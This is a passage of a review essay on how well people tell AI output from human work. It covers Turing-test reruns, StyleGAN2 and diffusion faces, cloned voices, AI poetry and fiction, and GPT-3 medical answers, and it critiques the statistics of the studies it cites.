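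Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games (89 of 150), LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The GPT-5 result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Its p-value is 0.023 before correction for testing several hypotheses and 0.05 after, and Jones and Bergen call it marginally significant. If three of those judges had chosen the person instead, even the uncorrected result would have missed the usual significance threshold on a simple test. The rerun is good evidence that judges couldn't reliably pick out the person after 15 minutes, but weak evidence that they were more likely to choose GPT-5.

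GPT-5's score can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa gives a cleaner comparison, since the model, persona and recruitment website stayed the same. Online participants picked it as the human in 65% of the short games and 56% of the longer ones. That drop suggests that the extra time helped judges, as does ELIZA's drop from 27% to 17%. But chance alone would produce a difference as large as LLaMa's about one time in nine. In the original five-minute experiment, judges also did better against LLaMa in the games that ran longer.

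Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 three-player games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In each game, a judge questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers excluded students of computer science and philosophy because Turing had said that judges shouldn't be experts on machines. Only one judge mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person. The researchers suggest that shorter time limits may explain why earlier studies found that models passed.

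Their result is the clearest counterexample to the San Diego findings, but much of the difference probably comes from the model. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and judges at San Diego picked GPT-4o, a model from the same family, as the human in only about a fifth of five-minute games when it had no persona. One error in 37 games is still well below that rate, so the unlimited time or the supervised setting may also have helped the judges.

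A short time limit doesn't by itself make judges rate AI as more human than real people. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a bot playing a character. Players facing a bot correctly identified it 60% of the time.

### Newer models and better-placed judges

GPT-5, the newest model in the San Diego games, dates from 2025. Jones and Bergen also did not recruit specialists in AI or psychology, so whether experts can identify these personas as AI remains open. Among the participants, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy.

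In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed 3,824 people a short story involving, for example, a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two written explanations of it, one by a human and one by an AI. Half the time they asked people to pick out the human explanation, and half the time the AI one. The two tasks are logically equivalent, since identifying one explanation also identifies the other, but people were right more often when asked for the AI explanation.

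| Task | d′ against GPT-4 | d′ against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Find the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

People stayed above chance throughout, but found GPT-5 much harder to identify than GPT-4. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and still 93% of the time for GPT-5. People noticed the length of GPT-4's answers, which was the main clue, but made less use of punctuation and typing errors, which mattered more with GPT-5. How the question is worded also matters for the Turing test, because Jones and Bergen asked judges to find the human, which may be the harder version of the question.

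Spoken conversation was easier for people to judge. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test of systems that talk aloud, human judges classified 73% of the dialogues correctly, including 84% of those between a person and a machine.

Judges who know the person being imitated should have the best chance of spotting the imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues built a language-model system to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the author and the system together about an invented emergency, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules discouraged questions that only the real author could answer. Thirteen of the twenty picked the author. With so few games, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing or may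 have been fairly good at telling the two apart. In ten other games, the system competed against the author's friends, who were also pretending to be the author. Judges chose the system seven times, which could also be luck.

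## Faces and voices

GPT-4.5 seemed more human than real people only when a persona prompt told it how to behave. Judges have also rated faces from NVIDIA's image generator StyleGAN2 as more human than real faces, though it had no such instructions. They have not done so with faces from some other generators or with cloned voices. Comparing these cases helps narrow down what misleads them.

### The study that named hyperrealism

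Miller and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment that Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published in 2022. Its 315 participants judged real and StyleGAN2 faces from four racial groups and were right 48.2% of the time, close to chance. When Miller and colleagues analyzed the White faces separately, they found that participants had called 69.5% of the White AI faces human but only 52.2% of the real White faces, for a d′ of −0.59. For the other faces, the shares were 50.5% and 51.3%, so participants were at chance. White faces made up only a quarter of the set, so the reversal barely showed in the overall average.

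Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new judges, all White residents of the United States. Each judge saw 50 AI faces and 50 real ones, one at a time, with no time limit. The set left out AI images with obvious flaws, and the real photographs matched the AI faces in sex, pose and expression. Judges called 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real ones human, for a mean d′ of −0.49. Four of the five faces most often taken for human were AI-generated, and 93% of the judges who saw the top one called it human.

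Some judges did well, and individual d′ values ranged from about −2 to 2. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, found that such differences are stable, with a correlation of 0.70 between people's scores on a similar test taken twice, a week apart. A general ability to tell similar objects apart predicted those scores better than face recognition, intelligence or experience with AI.

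### Why AI faces might look too typical

StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One turns random numbers into images of faces, and the other is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs. The first network gradually learns to produce images that the second can't identify as generated. It learns common combinations of features best, because the training photographs contain more of them.

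Miller and colleagues connect this to face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. In this theory, each face is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the average face is at the centre. Nobody knows what the dimensions are, but researchers can estimate a face's position indirectly, for instance by asking people how much it would stand out in a crowd. Most faces lie near the centre, while distinctive faces lie further out. Faces near the centre look familiar and often attractive, but they are hard to remember and easy to confuse with their neighbours.

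A generator that favours common features should produce too many average-looking faces. About 69% of the photographs used to train StyleGAN2 show White people. Miller and colleagues argue that the generator therefore learned the regularities of White faces best, which made its White faces especially average and especially convincing. Their explanation requires both that AI faces are more average than real ones and that this averageness is what persuades judges. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

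### The features judges misread

In a second experiment, 610 other people rated the same 200 faces without knowing that any were artificial. Each person scored the faces on one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or how alive the eyes looked. Miller and colleagues put the average ratings into a lens model alongside the first group's judgments. In the table, a negative effect means the attribute made AI faces seem more human than real ones, and a positive effect means it helped judges get the answer right.

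| Attribute | AI faces compared with real faces | How judges read it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proportions | more | sign of a human | −0.47 |
| Familiarity | more | sign of a human | −0.11 |
| Memorability | less | sign of AI | −0.10 |
| Attractiveness | more | sign of AI | +0.15 |
| Symmetry | more | sign of AI | +0.15 |
| Consistent lighting | more | sign of AI | +0.07 |
| Averageness | more | hardly used | 0.00 |

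Judges were right to suspect that attractive and symmetrical faces were AI-generated, but they wrongly took well-proportioned faces to be real, and that error outweighed everything they got right. They also strongly suspected faces with smooth skin, which made little difference because AI and real faces were about equally smooth.

Miller and colleagues write that the attributes explain most of the effect, but their figures suggest a little less than half. The total effect is −0.41, and −0.22 of it remains after the model accounts for all 14 attributes. So judges were also responding to something that Miller and colleagues had not measured. The analysis is also correlational, since they did not change a face's proportions to see whether the verdicts changed.

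A machine-learning classifier that used the same 14 ratings identified 94% of the faces correctly, including 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 real ones. This confirms that people can see the differences between the two kinds of face, even though they draw the wrong conclusion from them. A person might not reach 94% by looking, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and had the combined ratings of about 300 people for each face.

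### People who are exceptionally good with faces

In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), including four researchers from the 2023 study, tested whether super-recognisers, people exceptionally good at recognising faces, make the same mistake. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers with above-average skills each judged 200 White faces. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%.

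The super-recognisers also beat a typical sample by 15 percentage points, which would put that sample at about 42%, almost the same as Miller's judges (42.6%). On these faces, typical judges were below chance, motivated and slightly more skilled judges were at chance, and exceptional judges were a little above it. The groups overlapped a good deal, and some of the best individual judges were not super-recognisers.

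Dunn and colleagues measured averageness with neural networks trained to recognise people's identities, instead of human ratings. The networks placed the AI faces closer to the centre of face-space than the real ones, as Miller's account predicts. Super-recognisers used this cue correctly and were more likely to call a face AI the closer it lay to the centre. The other volunteers showed no such pattern and relied on apparent age, often assuming that older-looking faces were real.

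This supports the claim that AI faces are unusually average, but not the claim that averageness is persuasive. The people who noticed the averageness became more suspicious, and the others didn't respond to it.

### Faces from other generators

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found no hyperrealism in faces from a different kind of generator. The AI faces came from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. The researchers showed 20 of these faces and 20 real ones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, about half of whom were Black. The faces were Black, East Asian, South Asian and White. Judges called 74% of the real faces and 43% of the AI faces real, for a d′ of 0.85. They had only 2.75 seconds to look at each face, although they had first studied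 eight labelled examples and practised with feedback.

These judges rated the real faces as slightly less distinctive than the AI faces, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues had found. Ivory and colleagues therefore doubt that averageness can explain hyperrealism in general. They suggest that diffusion models may produce more varied faces, or that people are fooled only when AI faces resemble the ones they grew up seeing.

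The type of generator appears to affect how realistic AI faces look. McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* that diffusion faces seemed less realistic than GAN faces, even though diffusion is the newer technique. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 participants judged 96 faces and were right 58.4% of the time.

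A second group rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a seven-point scale. They gave real faces an average of 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70. They trusted the diffusion faces most, although the first group had found them easier to recognise as AI than the GAN faces. An AI profile picture may therefore be useful to a fraudster even if people would recognise it as AI in a detection test, because most people who see it aren't wondering whether the person exists.

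Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, reanalyzed the judgments of all 1,200 faces from that project (400 real, 400 GAN and 400 diffusion). They used software to locate 478 points on each face, then measured how far those points lay from the average real face of the same race and sex. The GAN and diffusion faces were about equally close to the average, and both were closer than the real faces. Judges still found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces, which is hard to explain if averageness is what makes a face convincing.

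Ivory and Nightingale also checked 24 combinations of source, race and sex, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of them as faces became more average. Their measure covers only the shape of the face, not skin, hair or background, so it may miss part of what people mean by an ordinary face. But their test is larger than any earlier one, and its result agrees with Miller's own lens model, in which averageness had an effect of zero.

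Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found that using White faces does not always produce the effect. They took AI faces from a commercial website, Generated Photos, cropped out the hair and outline, and converted them to greyscale. Their 54 participants correctly judged about 65% of the AI faces and 65% of the real ones. The participants had already seen each face twice in earlier parts of the experiment, which may have improved their accuracy.

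One of those earlier parts was a memory test, in which participants saw two faces and picked the one they had seen before. Sulimani and colleagues report that people remembered AI faces better (73% against 67%), whereas Miller found AI faces less memorable. The advantage comes entirely from pairs that mixed an AI face with a real one. People chose correctly 74.8% of the time when both faces were real and 65.5% of the time when both were AI-generated. In the mixed pairs, they picked the AI face about 80% of the time when they had seen it before, and still picked it about 42% of the time when they hadn't. They seem to have found the AI faces more familiar and harder to tell apart, as Miller's judges did.

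### Cloned voices

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, looked for the same effect in speech. They used software from ElevenLabs to make AI clones of real speakers, each based on about four minutes of recordings, and generic AI voices designed to match a given sex, age and accent. In each experiment, 50 British listeners heard one short sentence from each voice.

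Listeners who heard real voices mixed with clones judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. The difference could have been due to chance, and d′ was 0.10. Listeners who heard the same real voices mixed with generic AI voices judged 81% of the real voices and 41% of the generic ones to be human. In a third experiment with all three kinds, the figures were 72% for real voices, 70% for clones and 39% for generic voices.

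The first two experiments used the same real recordings, but the share that listeners accepted as human differed by 19 points. Convincing imitations apparently made people doubt real speakers. Similar doubt may be one reason Miller's judges accepted only about half of the real faces, but it can't explain why they accepted more of the AI faces, which they saw in the same session.

Lavan and colleagues edited breaths, clicks and hesitations out of both the real and the cloned recordings. That should have made the real speakers sound less human, but the clones still weren't rated as more real overall. Some individual clones were rated more real than the speakers they copied, but each comparison used only one sentence per voice.

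Ivory and colleagues used the same recordings of clones and real speakers in their own experiment, and their judges called 56% of the real voices and 49% of the clones human. Judges' skill with faces barely predicted their skill with voices. Judges who reported listening for breathing were slightly more accurate, which is odd if the recordings no longer contained any breaths.

### What separates these results

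| Study | AI items | AI items judged human | Real items judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid's data, White faces | StyleGAN2 | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Nightingale and Farid's data, other faces | StyleGAN2 | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Miller and colleagues, White faces | StyleGAN2 | 65.9% | 51.1% |
| Sulimani and colleagues, White faces | Generated Photos | 35% | 65% |
| Ivory and colleagues, four racial groups | Adobe Firefly | 43% | 74% |
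| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | ElevenLabs | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices only | ElevenLabs | 41% | 81% |

All the reversals in the table involve StyleGAN2 faces, as does the newest one, reported in *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 147 people rated faces while in a brain scanner. Both younger and older adults rated the StyleGAN2 faces as more real than photographs, and the gap was wider among people over 60.

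Washburn and colleagues also help to rule out one technical explanation for hyperrealism. People who use StyleGAN2 often apply truncation, a setting that keeps the model's random inputs close to their average and so gives cleaner but less varied faces. This could have made the faces artificially typical, but Washburn and colleagues turned truncation off and still found hyperrealism. However, they picked their images by hand from a much larger pool, which may have had a similar effect.

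This kind of selection probably matters, as it did for the online profiles that Jakesch and colleagues chose to seem human. But it can't fully explain the results, because researchers had also removed the flawed images from the Firefly set. It also doesn't explain why the reversal in Nightingale and Farid's data was limited to White faces, since they had screened every group the same way.

The race of the judges is a weaker explanation for the difference between White and other faces. Miller's judges were all White, while most of Ivory's were not, which fits the idea that people are fooled by faces like those around them. But 27% of Nightingale and Farid's participants were not White, and Miller and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers of these participants and those of the White participants. The make-up of the training photographs remains a plausible explanation.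 Miller and colleagues suggest comparing a GAN trained on equal numbers of faces of each race with GANs trained separately on different groups.

The studies also took their real photographs from different sources, which may explain part of the contrast. StyleGAN2 was trained on a collection of Flickr portraits that also supplied the real faces for Miller's and Washburn's experiments. Firefly was trained on stock photographs and openly licensed images, but Ivory and colleagues compared its faces with the Flickr portraits. Sulimani and colleagues took their real faces from a research database and their AI faces from a website. Judges in those last two experiments could have noticed a difference in photographic style, which would explain why they did better than chance, though not why Miller's judges did worse than chance.

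The best-supported explanation, which is narrower than the original one, is that StyleGAN2 produces White faces that look well proportioned and familiar, and most people take those qualities as signs of a real person. AI faces are also more average than real ones, so averageness is useful for detecting them, but there is little evidence that it fools people.

### Confidence

Miller and colleagues asked judges how confident they were after every face. Judges who made more mistakes about AI faces were more confident overall (a correlation of 0.39). For real faces, the more confident judges made fewer mistakes (−0.24). Both patterns would appear if confident people say "human" more often, because that answer is wrong for every AI face and right for every real one.

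A better measure is meta-d′, which captures how well a judge's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It was negative for 59% of the judges, who tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Both d′ and meta-d′ were negative for 51% of all judges. Miller and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overestimate themselves.

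A simpler interpretation is that judges who read the cues backwards feel surest about the faces with the strongest cues, which are the ones they are most likely to get wrong. Misplaced confidence would then be part of the reversal, and it should disappear when judges do better. Most of the later results with faces fit this. Dunn's volunteers scored at chance and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, while the super-recognisers were more often right when they felt sure. Ivory's judges, who were well above chance on faces, were also more confident about their correct answers. The results for voices fit less well, because the same judges were slightly above chance but tended to be slightly more confident when they were wrong.

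Chow and colleagues found no link between confidence and accuracy, but they measured confidence with only one general question before the test began. That question may be closer to how people think about the problem in daily life. In Gilbert (2026), *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, Amy Dawel, who worked on both the 2023 study and Dunn's, says that many people base their confidence on images from popular tools such as ChatGPT and DALL·E, which are less realistic than the output of the best face generators. These people have learned to look for distorted teeth and glasses that merge into the skin. The researchers had removed images with such flaws before the experiments began, as a careful fraudster would.

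## Poems and fiction

People who judged StyleGAN2's faces misread something in the picture, but people who judge poems may be misled by their own enjoyment. The best-known evidence comes from Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. Their proposed explanation is still worth testing, but their numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the imitations came from ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date.

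### Ten poets and ChatGPT 3.5

Porter and Machery took five of the less popular poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five for each, good or bad. 1,634 people each judged ten poems, five by one named poet and five imitations of that poet.

Only 46.6% of the 16,340 judgements were correct. Since everyone saw as many AI poems as genuine ones, readers must have called the AI poems human about seven percentage points more often, which gives a d′ of roughly −0.17. This is a much weaker reversal than Miller and colleagues found with faces, and readers barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.005). Still, the five poems that readers least often called human were all genuine, and four of the five they most often called human were AI poems. About 90% of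 the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, but those with more experience did no better.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and wit, using seven-point scales. The researchers told one group that poets had written all the poems, told another that an AI program had, and told the third nothing. Readers who were told the poems were by AI rated their overall quality 0.81 points lower than readers who were told they were by poets, regardless of the actual author. Yet the AI poems scored about a point higher than the genuine ones, and each of the five AI poems scored higher than all five genuine ones. Originality was the only quality on which the AI poems did not score clearly higher.

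Later research found the same two effects in fiction. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, in which readers consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI wrote it. The business school Michigan Ross puts the average drop at 6.2%. All the samples came from ChatGPT, so the experiments measure the effect of the label, not how AI writing compares with human writing.

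Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three of them by ChatGPT, and gave some readers a false label, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

### From "I like it" to "a human made it"

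Porter and Machery argue that the reversal they found occurs because AI poems are simple enough for casual readers to follow, and readers like poems they can follow. In their account, readers also expect to like human poetry more than machine poetry, so they conclude that a person wrote the poems they enjoy and suspect that a machine wrote the ones that baffle them.

The first step has good support. When readers explained their answers, they wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense", or something similar, 144 times about genuine poems and 29 times about AI ones. One genuine poem, by T.S. Eliot, satirises a defunct Boston newspaper and refers to a 17th-century French moralist. The AI poems in the second experiment had obvious subjects, such as sadness or the beauty of nature.

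The second step is plausible, since people tend to like what they can process easily, but nobody tested it by making a difficult poem easier and checking whether its ratings rose. Readers rated the AI poems about a point higher even in groups where every poem carried the same label, so their preference did not depend on a mistake about who wrote the poems. The lower ratings for poems labeled as AI fit the third step, the expectation that human work will be better.

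Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, tested the last step by reanalysing the group that had no labels. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave its quality. The AI poems scored 1.12 points higher in this group, which should have made readers call them human about 13 percentage points more often. The actual gap was 6 percentage points (61% against 55%). This rough calculation suggests that readers who liked both kinds equally would have called the human poems human slightly more often. Porter and Machery's own analysis is consistent with this, because the reversal disappears once they account for the ratings.

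Readers may also enjoy a poem more because they already think a person wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that readers rated the poems they judged human 0.89 points higher than those they judged AI-written. The label alone had moved ratings by 0.81 points, so belief could explain nearly all of that gap. Readers rated each poem before saying who wrote it, but the consent form had told them the study was about authorship, so they may have been guessing from the first line. But belief alone doesn't explain the reversal, because something must first have made readers suspect that AI wrote the genuine poems.

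Chen and colleagues found the same link in a much larger picture test that a popular blog ran in 2024. Readers judged whether 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, were made by humans or AI, and 9,152 people both named a favourite and judged it. Of these, 76.6% called their favourite human-made, while other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The link held for every picture and was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones.

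It was strongest among people who disliked AI art, as one would expect if belief affects enjoyment, but it was still about two thirds as strong among those who liked AI art most. Of the people who disliked AI art most, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed a person had made it.

These judges did better than chance overall, calling 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI pictures human-made (d′ of about 0.53). They took liking a picture as a sign that a human had made it, which helped them when their favourites were human-made and hurt them about equally when their favourites were AI-made. They chose AI favourites only slightly more often than expected from the mix of pictures. The same habit hurt accuracy more with ChatGPT's poems, because readers preferred the imitations.

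People also make the inference in reverse, from poor quality to AI authorship. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), a study of Amazon reviews, found that some reviewers call a book AI-generated simply to complain that it is shallow or generic.

### Ernest Davis's critique

The computer scientist Ernest Davis read ChatGPT's 50 poems and criticized both the poems and the study in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). Some of his objections count against Porter and Machery's conclusions, while others concern only the quality of the poems.

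The most damaging objection is to the word "indistinguishable" in their title. Davis proposes classifying a poem as AI-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule gets about 88% of both kinds right. Davis wrote it after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy, but it also correctly classifies 85% of the 702 poems in a published anthology as human-written. So the readers could easily have told the poems apart if they had known what to look for.

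This does not undermine the 46.6% figure. Readers can judge AI poems to be human more often than genuine ones only if the two kinds differ in some way, and Davis's rule identifies one such difference. Porter and Machery found weak evidence that readers took rhyme as a sign of a human poet, although 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout and only 40% of the genuine ones did. Davis expects readers would score very high after seeing five examples of each kind, but Porter and Machery did not test this.

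The choice of poets limits how widely the finding applies. Davis notes that most of the ten did not write for a mass audience, and suspects that readers would have liked Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost more. Four of the five genuine Chaucer poems were in Middle English, so to some extent the experiment compared difficult poems with easy ones. Davis also noticed that one "Chaucer" imitation copies the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* and one "Dickinson" imitation begins with a real Dickinson stanza, but two poems are too few to produce the overall result.

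Davis also complains that the AI poems contain almost no original thought or metaphor and that, apart from the Shakespearean sonnets, they don't resemble the style of the poets they imitate. Even if this is true, readers still judged them human more often than the real poems, and that mistake is more striking if the AI poems are bad. Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation that readers found the AI poems easier, and grants that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be reasonable.

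Readers also preferred easy poems long before AI could write them. Davis recalls an experiment that the critic I.A. Richards described in 1929. Students commented on 13 poems without knowing who wrote them. Some praised sentimental verse, and one called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read.

### Newer models and other languages

In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in Czech with GPT-4.5. They cut existing poems short, had the model write the next stanza, and showed 126 people either that stanza or the poet's own. Participants identified the source correctly 45.8% of the time. The researchers describe this as chance, but their 95% confidence interval (43.3% to 48.3%) is entirely below 50%.

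The whole shortfall came from contemporary verse, on which participants were right only 40.2% of the time, compared with 51.4% on nonsense poems. Participants thought the AI stanzas in the contemporary group made far more sense than the poets' own (2.49 against 1.61 on a five-point scale), as Porter and Machery's explanation would predict. But the experiment used only 16 pairs of stanzas in all, so a few obscure ones could have greatly affected the results.

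In other studies, readers did not judge AI poems to be human more often than genuine ones. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates called 54% of the genuine poems and 52% of the AI poems human, which is no better or worse than guessing. Four readers with over ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry also struggled to identify AI poems in that tradition, according to *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026).

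### Trained readers and general readers

Most of these participants had little literary training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared ordinary readers with trained ones. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 excerpts from each author.

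The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabelled pairs of passages, one human and one AI. The writers never judged their own work. Participants chose the better-written passage or, in a separate task, the one closer to a real excerpt by the imitated author. They did not have to say which was human. The human passages also imitated someone else's style, and the writers might have done better in their own.

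The researchers next fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded the excerpts later used in the comparison from the training data. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Readers and question | Ordinary prompting | After fine-tuning |
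|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, writing quality | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | about 57% | 70% |
| Trained readers, closeness to the author's style | about 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | about 51% | 80% |

The figures for ordinary prompting are converted from the published odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.16 where trained readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time, which is odds of less than 3 to 1. Their ratio divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds in the same pairs, which squares the preference. Trained readers therefore preferred human writing to the output of prompted models by between 2 and 3 to 1, not by the six to eight times that the paper describes. The conversion doesn't change the direction of any result.

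Fine-tuning turned the trained readers' clear preference for human writing into a modest preference for AI writing. Other differences may explain part of the change, because the fine-tuned comparison covered fewer authors and only one of the three models. It also used only one AI passage per author, too few to show that the model can reliably imitate any particular author. The general readers' preference for prompted AI is small but resembles the result of a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

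### Why the studies conflict

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) argues that studies of AI fiction disagree because their readers want different things. It combines five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. In one collection, business students preferred the AI's film synopses 57.6% of the time. In another, literature students preferred AI stories 23% of the time. Critics comparing GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron preferred the AI 13% of the time, and experts comparing AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker* preferred the AI 2.2% of the time.

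For each reader, the researchers trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, based on 17 measurable features such as sentence length and changes of mood. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most in these models, without using any information about expertise. This produced one group of mostly ordinary readers, for whom readability, varied vocabulary and elaborate sentences mattered most, and another of mostly experts, for whom the range of themes, sentence rhythm and shifts in emotion mattered more.

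This explanation is persuasive, but the data can't fully separate the effect of who the readers were from the effect of what they read. The business students compared a small AI model with average writers, whereas the experts compared larger models with accomplished professionals. The experts may have rejected the AI stories partly because the human ones were so good. The collections also contained different stories, which could by itself explain why different features mattered. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoids this problem because both groups compared the same passages, and they still disagreed about prompted AI. Marco and colleagues studied only short fiction, so their two groups of readers may not apply to poetry.

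### Is the expert right?

When trained and general readers disagree about which passage is better, knowing who wrote each one doesn't settle the question. One reason to trust the trained readers is that they agreed with one another much more, evidently because they were responding to features of the text that other trained readers could also see. On the quality of prompted passages, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. For passages from fine-tuned models, it was 0.67, compared with 0.12.

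They have also read more, and some faults are noticeable only after reading many poems. A person who reads one AI poem may enjoy its neat rhymes, but Davis read all 50 and noticed that nearly all used the same few forms. Davis considers it close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation, because one could measure the real poem's greater richness and sophistication.

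But agreement doesn't make a verdict correct, since people who trained in similar programmes may have learned the same tastes. Measuring richness shows which passage is better only if readers value richness. Trained readers may also have marked passages down because they suspected AI. With ordinary prompting, they were less likely to choose a passage the more strongly a commercial AI detector flagged it. Clichés explained about 16% of that link, which was much weaker among general readers. A trained reader might dislike a cliché because it is tedious or because it suggests a machine wrote the passage, and the experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. After the AI was fine-tuned, the detector flagged only 3% of its passages, and the trained readers no longer preferred the human ones.

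An expert's verdict deserves more weight on questions that depend on knowing other writing, such as whether an image is fresh or whether a poem sounds like Sylvia Plath. Experts have no special authority over what a casual reader should enjoy. Experience with poetry also didn't help readers tell whether a human or an AI had written a poem in Porter and Machery's study or in the one by Marklová and colleagues, though neither study included many professionals.

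## Medical answers, programming answers and research ideas

Physicians can check medical advice, programmers can run code, and researchers can test whether an idea works, but no experiment can settle whether a Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation of one. These checks matter because judges may prefer an AI answer because it is better, because it only sounds better, or because the human answer next to it is poor.

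### Medical advice from GPT-3 and from doctors

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how members of the public respond to AI advice that physicians doubt. (NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients. Four physicians then said whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as a third option. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

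In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing who had written it.

| Type of answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Completeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted about seven in eight of the AI answers that physicians had doubted. The high-accuracy AI answers scored reliably higher than the doctors' answers, but the low-accuracy ones scored only slightly higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants said they were about equally likely to follow the advice in all three kinds of answer.

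Their preference for the AI answers did not come from mistaking them for a doctor's. In a separate experiment, 98 other people guessed the source and were right about half the time for every type of answer. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The 87% is not quite a false positive rate, because "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong. An answer that three physicians marked "maybe" and the fourth marked accurate still counted as low. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found the AI and doctors' answers equally accurate on average, while three of the original four, who did know, rated the AI answers lower. Some of the "low-accuracy" advice may therefore have been acceptable. Some of the doctors' advice may also have been poor, since the researchers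 did not sort it by accuracy.

The doctors also wrote badly. One began by copying out the patient's question, and another made several typing errors in advice about taping an athlete's fingers. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than GPT-3's, although they were about the same length.

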